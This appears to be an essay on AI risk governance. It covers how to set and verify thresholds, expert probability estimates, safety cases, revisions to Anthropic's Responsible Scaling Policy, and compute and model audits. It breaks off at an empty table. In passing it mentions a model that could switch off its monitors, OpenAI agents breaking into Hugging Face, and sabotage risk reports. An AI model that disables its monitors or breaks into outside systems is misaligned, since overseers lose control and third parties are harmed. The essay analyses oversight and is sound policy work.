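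A limit that only informs a decision is easy to ignore. This makes the duty to notify a regulator the most useful part of the proposal, since that duty can be strict even if the final decision is left to judgement. A false alarm would then mean a meeting or some extra testing, and the developer could not quietly decide that an estimate above the limit didn't matter.

Stating a probability would also be a change for developers. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe, and have paid less attention to how likely that is. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reviewed their published policies and found none that expressed acceptable risk as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions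 of dollars in economic damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

### Three experts and one limit

Suppose the developer does have a limit of 10⁻³ a year on the chance of a catastrophe, and asks three experts to estimate that chance for its new model. They answer 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Two of the estimates are below the limit and one is ten times the limit, so the developer has to combine them.

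The arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 3.4 × 10⁻³, which is more than three times the limit. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 10⁻⁴, which is a tenth of the limit. Whether the model breaches the limit therefore depends on which average the developer uses.

The arithmetic mean is the overall probability of catastrophe if each of the three experts has a one-in-three chance of being exactly right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making noisy guesses at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. With only three answers, it is hard to tell which description fits.

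Each method also gives some experts too much power. The most worried expert accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean and could cause a breach alone with any answer above 3 × 10⁻³. The geometric mean gives too much weight to low estimates. Even if the most worried expert thought a catastrophe was 90% likely, the geometric mean would be only about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the model would pass. If one expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the others believed.

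A regulator could specify the averaging method in advance, and any two auditors would then calculate the same result from the same answers. But the regulator would have to use judgement to choose the method, and someone would still have to pick the experts. If the developer had left out the most worried of the three, both averages would have been well below the limit. Publishing each expert's estimate and reasons would at least let others see how much the result depended on one person.

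### When the baseline moves

The experts also need to know whether they are estimating absolute risk, which is the total chance of a harm from every source, or marginal risk, which is what one model adds. Criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so it would make little sense to hold a developer responsible for all cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues therefore generally prefer a marginal limit when AI worsens an existing risk. They would state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

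A limit on marginal risk is measured from a baseline, and competitors can raise that baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2 in 1,000 a year, and the limit allows a new model to add up to 1 in 1,000 to the risk from what is already available. One developer releases a model that adds 0.9 in 1,000, which brings the total to 2.9 in 1,000. A rival compares its own model with this new total and adds another 0.9. After five such releases, the risk is 6.5 in 1,000, more than three times the starting level, and every developer has complied. If the limit were measured from the original baseline, the second release would have exceeded it.

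Developers can reasonably reply that withholding a model protects almost nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. This is true of a close copy, but less so of a model that is slightly more dangerous than its rivals. The argument is more troubling when a developer counts models its competitors have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

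*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists "net new" risk among the criteria a capability must meet before the company will track it. Whether a risk is new depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so rivals' later releases can't raise that baseline.

An absolute limit would prevent it too, but regulators would have to decide how to share the permitted risk. If 30 models each carried a separate one-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3% a year, even though every model met its own limit. A regulator could cap the total instead, but would then have to divide it among developers, including companies that have not yet entered the market.

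### The case for continuing

Regulators in some industries ask operators for an argument as well as a number. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have a history of using safety cases. Operators of British nuclear plants must submit one that sets out the hazards and explains why reducing the risk further would cost too much. The regulator reviews it, and the operator must update it regularly, especially after a significant change to the plant.

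For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk". A safety case therefore requires the same final judgement as a vague duty, but the developer has to show the reasoning behind it. The developer might argue, for example, that a training run is safe because the model is unlikely to attack outside computers, its isolated environment would contain an attack, and monitors would stop anything that escaped, with separate evidence for each claim. If a reviewer then discovers that the model can switch off the monitors, the reviewer knows which part of the argument has failed.

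A reviewer can do this only if the claims are specific enough to be proven wrong and the evidence is available to check. The developer also has to state its assumptions and say what new finding would invalidate the safety case. The review has to be able to change the decision, since otherwise the safety case only explains a choice the developer has already made.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but it could fall short of one. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because it is hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or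 nuclear power.

The guidelines make the argument reviewable in several ways. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member must write a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to check the evidence. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

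One part of the guidelines works as an objective threshold. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. The pause depends only on whether the deadline has passed, so nobody has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not deployment.

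The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about relying on a list of dangers, presumably because a very capable model might find one that nobody had listed. Jackson and colleagues find the same difficulty in applying nuclear methods to AI. A dissenting colleague may notice a danger missing from the list, but can't show that adding it makes the list complete.

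OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review to advance from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access.

### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Other researchers are trying to produce the estimates that a numerical limit would need. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) distinguishes risk models, which trace the events that lead to harm and aim to cover every scenario, from safety cases, which follow a line of argument. It describes quantitative modelling of AI risk as "still in its infancy".

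The most detailed attempt so far concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The paper first estimates these factors for a world with little or no use of AI, then estimates how each would change as AI systems improved on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

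In a hypothetical example, 50 groups each attack four times a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million in damage from each success. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of $20 million a year. If AI raised them to 60 groups, six attacks, 8% and $2.5 million, the expected loss would be $72 million, 3.6 times as much, although no single figure rose by more than 60%. Errors multiply in the same way, so if all four estimates were double the true values, the result would be 16 times the true value.

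For one of the nine attacks, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Estimates were therefore least certain for the most capable AI systems, the ones a frontier limit would apply to. Murray and colleagues combined the experts' answers by sampling from each person's range of estimates. If each expert has equal weight, the average of the combined result is the arithmetic mean of the experts' individual averages, so one very worried expert can dominate the result, as in the example of the three experts.

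Finding experts for every scenario is slow and expensive, so the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human ones but often much lower quantities, and their estimate of the total risk was lower. Their estimates were also more certain, especially for highly capable AI. A developer that used simulated experts to check its compliance with a risk limit could pass where a human panel would have found a breach.

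In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. One expert reviewed each model's starting figures, and one checked the simulated experts' answers for implausible values. These reviews can catch obvious mistakes, but they don't show that the models predict real losses.

Cybercrime should eventually provide that evidence, because attacks are common enough for researchers to compare predicted losses with actual ones. Such evidence is much harder to get for rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator gives equal weight to the three experts who answered 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², and ten years pass without a catastrophe. Even the expert who answered 10⁻² would have given this outcome a probability of about 90%, so it is only weak evidence about who was right. Updating the weights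 by Bayes' rule lowers the average from 3.4 × 10⁻³ only to about 3.1 × 10⁻³, still three times the limit. By then, the models the experts assessed would be long out of date.

Expert opinion therefore has to fill most of the gap for now. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates, and expresses the hope that tests and trials will eventually make AI risk models less dependent on these estimates. But nuclear experts can draw on decades of reactor operation, while experts on AI takeover have no past cases to study.

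By September 2026, researchers had not agreed on how to validate a risk model. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, list validation among the open questions and find no consensus on the best current method. Some of them, including Murray, had worked on the cyber models, so this assessment comes partly from people who favour quantification. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act nevertheless calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, so each developer has to choose a method before anyone knows which ones work.

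Murray and colleagues argue more modestly that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "severe" may not realise that one expects ten attackers and the other 1,000. Once they write the figures down, they know what to investigate next, even if neither figure is good enough for deciding whether a model may be released.

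## What happens when developers judge their own compliance?

Nobody can yet estimate a frontier model's risk well enough to determine compliance from a number alone, so people inside the company usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic has the longest public record of such decisions. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other frontier developer had a safety framework, and had revised it eight times by July 2026.

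Over those three years, Anthropic gave itself more discretion, first over how to test its models and then over what to do about the results. Karnofsky, who led the largest rewrite, says the old commitments put pressure on the company's judgement, while critics say Anthropic broke a promise.

### From fixed tests to written arguments

Version 1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before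 selling a product in its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit Trust*. Changes to the policy needed approval from Anthropic's board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

Many of the testing rules were specific enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. The board approved the evaluations in advance, and Anthropic had to repeat them every three months. Other rules set a figure of 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety margin for further scaling. In a review after the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts. In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. It had also replaced some placeholder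 tasks without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required an update. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, relaxed several of the rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had pushed teams to run tests rather than improve them. It also replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with a requirement that testers match the "expected efforts of potential adversaries". That may better describe what matters, but it is much harder to check against a log.

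The larger change was that Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. It argued that such tests might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that the best ones changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, staff had to write a Capability Report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether to accept the argument.

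Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still set strict requirements for cases where the company could not show that a model was below a threshold. Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and bring in ASL-3 safeguards, or temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If neither was possible, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was ready. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these steps.

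In February 2026, Anthropic loosened the consequences too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also dropped its general commitment to pause, although it still promises delays in some situations that depend on its competitors.

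Version 3.0 introduced two kinds of document to make up for this. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic grades itself on them. A Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, covers its released models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires each report to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether models have crossed any thresholds, explain why the benefits justify the risk, and describe any important changes in safeguards since the previous report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer again have the final say, but the board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already impose.

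### The moving threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that can do AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. Such AI could make models improve faster than anyone can test them.

| Version | Threshold | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | None for AI research; the nearest was for autonomous replication | Stronger safeguards |
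| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can "significantly advance AI development" (Anthropic's summary) | Stronger safeguards |
| 2.2 (May 2025), lower | "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" | ASL-3 security and a written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
| 2.2 (May 2025), upper | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |
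| 3.0 (February 2026) | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Work on Roadmap goals; outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | As in 3.0 |

Version 2.2 quantified the upper threshold. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, by multiplying yearly factors of 4.2 for extra compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. The threshold was two years of such progress in one, which meant growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. With a factor of 2, yearly growth would have been about 24-fold and the threshold about 550-fold, so a team that guessed 2 could have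 declared the threshold crossed at roughly half the growth.

The wording of version 3.0 was also ambiguous. It could mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity or that it had doubled the pace of progress, which is much harder to achieve. Anthropic chose the second meaning in version 3.1.

Version 3.4 also settled what to compare progress with. Suppose that without AI doing research, progress would have slowed from ninefold growth a year to threefold, but AI does enough of the research to keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because ninefold growth would otherwise have taken two years. Anthropic would not count this as an acceleration, because the overall trend has not changed and might continue. It wants the threshold to mark the point at which AI starts improving AI dramatically faster, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

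The definition has become more detailed but not much more objective. To apply it, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help and judge whether automation plausibly caused the difference. The lowest AI research threshold is also much higher than it was in 2025, when replacing one junior researcher was enough to reach it.

### A zone of ambiguity

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had expected capability thresholds to be clearer. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high, and longer studies gave mixed results and were soon out of date. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

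The zone exists because a company needs much more evidence to convince others that a model is dangerous than to become worried itself. Suppose a company will call a model safe only if it thinks the chance that the model would seriously help terrorists is below 5%, and can persuade a government to act only by showing that the chance is above 80%. If its best estimate is 40%, it can't call the model safe or persuade the government to act. Under version 2.2, it would have to add safeguards anyway.

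Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event it could use to persuade governments and other developers to require the same safeguards. That plan needed evidence of high risk, which Anthropic didn't have. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a model would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for such a campaign to succeed.

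### How Anthropic and OpenAI made close calls

Anthropic first faced this problem in practice in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 protections for some of its models. It could no longer make a good enough case that none of its models could significantly help a novice build a weapon, but it had not established that any of them could. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

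Because of the precaution, Anthropic built classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers and limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a very large file of weights harder to steal. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The work needed many busy teams to cooperate, including those that ran the production systems, handled customer complaints about false alarms and dealt with partners who served the models elsewhere. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal justified that effort.

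Anthropic had also made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required the standard to stop theft by "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was a jailbreak that many people could use, and that a few employees capable of theft hardly affected that danger. This is a reasonable argument about the risk from novices, but the company narrowed the standard just before it had to comply, which is awkward. Karnofsky says some people had believed Anthropic was aiming to stop even those employees, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

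The evidence on AI research was less clear. Under the 2025 policy, the simple way to rule out both research thresholds was to show that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that could do these tasks had not necessarily crossed either threshold, but Anthropic then had to test for the thresholds themselves. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

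Anthropic therefore supplemented the determination with a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Such a report covers much of what Anthropic would have had to write if it had declared the lower threshold crossed. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical cyber capability, the level above the one it had assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembled Anthropic's precaution of May 2025, which also rested on what the developer could not exclude. OpenAI went further in September and classified Astra as Critical. A developer can evidently put a model in its most serious category even when it gains from release. But this is only one case, and it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if the same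 label forced it to stop training for a year.

### The pressure not to declare

Anthropic faced roughly that prospect with its own upper thresholds. The policy included little about ASL-4 and nothing definite about higher levels, but staff generally understood that the company would need to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. RAND, a research organisation, judged the strongest level of such security "currently not possible" in a report that Anthropic cites. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way for the company to be ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

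He says the people assessing the models knew that declaring one of these thresholds crossed could be extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would do the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capability or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

Goals that nobody expected to reach also made poor targets. Work on ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but to prepare for ASL-4, Anthropic had to choose between efforts that were unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements that might never meet the requirement. Karnofsky compares this to a race, which he would run faster if he tried for a personal record than if he tried for a world record. For each goal in the new Roadmap, Anthropic therefore asked whether the people who would do the work thought it was possible,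 and whether the company might later wish it had spent the effort on something else.

Karnofsky also expects people to write more honest reports when an unwelcome conclusion no longer triggers a pause. A Risk Report can describe a high risk without having to conclude, as a safety case must, that the system is safe enough.

### The dispute over the pause commitment

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes the policy's rewrite as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had called it empty. A reader who wanted to give Yudkowsky credit asked where he had said so in advance.

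Other critics had taken the policy more seriously. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another said people had relied on the commitment when choosing careers. In their view, a promise to pause under certain conditions is worth little if the company can change those conditions when they become inconvenient.

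Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. But he says a large voluntary pause was never a core goal, and earlier versions did let the company relax its safeguards in some circumstances if a rival was acting dangerously. He doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy, so he thinks the industry loses little by admitting this. He wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that looser commitments are worse.

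He also rejects the suggestion that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. He began pushing for version 3 in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work, which is good evidence that a complete rewrite was difficult. Smaller changes, some of them important, have been much quicker. In the four and a half months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic published four more versions, three of which altered a capability threshold.

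Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who had defended the original policy, replied that its text made clear when the company would pause, but agreed that Anthropic could change the text. He had always thought such policies depended on governments turning them into regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he sees the new version as relying on transparency instead. His critics answered that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came, a condition the policy did not state.

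Both sides can be right, because a rule can be clear without being binding. Even an objective threshold would not have helped. If Anthropic had promised to pause at exactly 10²⁷ FLOP, everyone could have agreed on when the promise applied, but the board could still have changed the number before the company reached it.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but became more positive as they studied it. They consider three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which the company believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and published more about its models. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that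 Anthropic would pause.

They remain worried that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been an expensive and therefore credible signal of danger, and they don't expect a Risk Report that justifies release despite high risk to get the same reaction. Karnofsky believes a pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money. He thinks a pause could be right in other circumstances, but doesn't think he can define them well enough to commit to pausing.

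Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic's reasoning implies, the company should campaign harder for it.

### Did judgement weaken the safeguards?

The record up to version 3.0 only partly supports the critics. Anthropic activated ASL-3 under version 2, after it had stopped naming tests in advance and without proof that any model had crossed the threshold. Whoever made that decision had to show that the model was safe rather than wait for proof that it was dangerous. A fixed test might have triggered the safeguards earlier or later, depending on its pass mark. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

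Anthropic weakened its promises about future actions, but mostly by rewriting its policy rather than by misjudging a model. Security against states became a recommendation, and Anthropic no longer has to write a case about misaligned models at the lower research threshold, although Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

Rewrites made the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. In version 3.0, it applied to harm "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, harm comparable to the pandemic has been enough, but a model must give more help. Instead of significantly helping an expert-backed team, it must now stand in for one of the few specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work. A model could therefore cross either the old or the new threshold without crossing the other.

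Anthropic's decisions also differed in how much of a burden caution would have been. It took the cautious view when the safeguards were manageable, and it says that implementing ASL-3 placed a reasonable burden on its operations. When caution might have meant a long pause, it changed the policy before any model had crossed the threshold. This pattern fits a company whose judgement bends under commercial pressure, but it also fits one that sensibly puts its effort where it can reduce risk most efficiently. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, and the second comes largely from people with a stake in the company, including Karnofsky, who is married to its president.

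### Did strict thresholds distort the judgement?

The main evidence that assessors gave in to pressure is Karnofsky's account of that pressure. He was in a position to see it, and the admission does not flatter his employer. But he was also arguing for the change, and he says the pressure did not produce an unreasonable decision. His account supports the claim that assessors felt pushed towards a particular answer, but doesn't establish that they gave it.

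The thresholds were not rigid either; only the consequence of crossing one was strict. By January 2025, when Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time, the company chose its own tests and its executives decided what the results meant. This kind of pressure arises only when a decision is open to argument and one of the answers carries a large penalty. If the trigger had been a count of training operations, executives could have delayed the run or changed the policy, but they would have gained little by pressuring the people who did the counting.

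A developer can therefore ease the problem either by reducing the penalty, as Anthropic did, or by keeping it and giving the decision to someone who would not bear it. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and it notes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. For now, its policy gives outsiders a much smaller role. Anthropic must commission a public review of a Risk Report if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and its leaders judge that the redactions hide something important. The Trust can request a review at other times. Karnofsky says the company wants regular reviews sooner than the policy requires, but hesitated to promise them before it had found suitable reviewers.

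Lowering the penalty has not removed it. Calling a model very dangerous in a Risk Report could still alarm customers and regulators, so the people writing the report will have a reason to prefer a milder conclusion. Williams and Freund describe the arrangement as Anthropic grading its own homework.

Under version 3.4, the same two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and propose changes to the policy that governs it. The officer also settles disputes about what the policy means. The board must approve any change, but Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A company could give up some of this control and still be free to correct its mistakes, for example by promising never to apply a looser threshold to a model it has already begun to train.

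## What can outsiders verify?

Giving the decision to someone outside the company would help only if that person could check whether a model had crossed the threshold. Even a precisely worded threshold may be hard for an outsider to check. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about an exact limit on nuclear tests because neither could measure the other's explosions well enough to tell whether they exceeded it.

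### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). They agreed on what the limit meant, but for years neither let the other take measurements at its test sites, so each had to infer yields from seismic waves recorded at distant stations.

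Seismologists convert the magnitude of these waves into a yield with a formula that they fit to explosions of known size. American scientists had data mainly from Nevada, where one standard formula is

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. However, the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more energy than the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site, in what is now Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal from Kazakhstan. Researchers later published a separate formula for that site:

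m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

By this formula, a legal Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Putting 6.08 into the Nevada formula would give a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

American officials knew about the difference and corrected for it, but experts disagreed about how large the correction should be. The Reagan administration said its estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, so a test it put at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. In 1984 it nevertheless told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", though it conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Many academic seismologists thought the Soviet Union was complying. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the pattern of Soviet tests was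 consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

To reduce the uncertainty, the original treaty required each country to tell the other the yields and locations of some past tests, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the United States put off, partly because it considered verification too weak. In 1988, each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. One of their instruments was a cable in a hole near the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushed the cable indicated the yield. A new protocol gave both countries the right to use this method on tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, but it took effect only in December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last test.

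The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit on nuclear tests stayed at 150 kilotons while the ability to observe explosions improved. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is just as exact, but training happens in data centres that few outsiders can enter. Conversely, a vague threshold can be easy to observe. If a rule applied once a developer made a model "widely available", lawyers could dispute borderline cases, but anyone could see whether the model was offered for public download.

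The treaty's negotiators also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because weapon designers could not predict yields exactly. A compute rule might need a similar allowance for a training run that goes slightly over its planned total.

### Chips, power and training records

To check a claim about compute, an outsider would usually need to know how many chips the developer used, for what purpose and for how long. But the number of chips alone is sometimes enough to rule out a large training run. Suppose each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed. A company with 5,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so it could not have completed a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time unless it rented or hid other chips. A company with 70,000 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations,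 enough to cross the threshold, but it might have used the chips to serve customers instead.

Electricity use has the same limitation. It can show that a data centre was busy, but the chips could have been training one large model, training ten small ones or running models for the public.

Training records can settle the question if they are complete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of the leading developers examine records of how a company allocates its computing power. These records would help an auditor check a declared training run, but to rule out undeclared runs, the auditor would also need to account for the company's other chips. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with continuous monitoring and cryptographic logs that prove how a model was trained. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested a related method in *Tools for Verifying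 Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), but only on small language models such as GPT-2.

A company determined to cheat might tamper with the logs or the chips. Brundage and colleagues propose countering this with chips that can attest to their own workload, short-notice inspections, and bounties for employees who reveal unaccounted-for compute. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering. These measures were still proposals in January 2026.

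### Testing another company's model

To check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, outsiders need the right version of the model, enough time, and outputs that the company's safety filters have not blocked. They have often lacked some of these. The evaluation team that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release and reported that it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to make a reliable judgement (quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*).

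Brundage and colleagues say that some recent assessments have reached the lowest of the assurance levels they describe, at which evaluators can test several versions of a model, read its written reasoning and switch off classifiers that block dangerous questions.

The number of hours that outsiders spent testing a model means little unless their level of access is also known. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes weighting each hour by the tester's independence and access. The access weight would be 1 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for the ordinary public interface. Mehta offers these weights only as placeholders, since nobody has measured how much more testers learn with greater access.

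An outsider who tests only the released version of a model can't tell whether a more capable internal model crossed a threshold months before. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

### The evidence behind a risk judgement

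Because a judgement that risk is acceptable depends on more than the model, an outsider checking it would need to see the company's test results, security records and past incidents, and the reasons that persuaded its executives. Some of this checking already happens. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with important employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this non-public evidence.

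The table separates the checks that people already use from those that have had only small trials or exist only as proposals.

| Threshold | In use | Small trials or pilots | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimates from public information | Cryptographic proof of how someone trained a small model | Complete chip accounting, workload attestation, surprise inspections |
| Capability | Time-limited tests, sometimes without safety filters | Tests of selected internal models during development | Continuous monitoring of every model |
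| Risk | Reviews of selected internal documents, with interviews | Outside teams working inside the company | Authority to examine any decision as the company makes it |

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence such a finding deserves.

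| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
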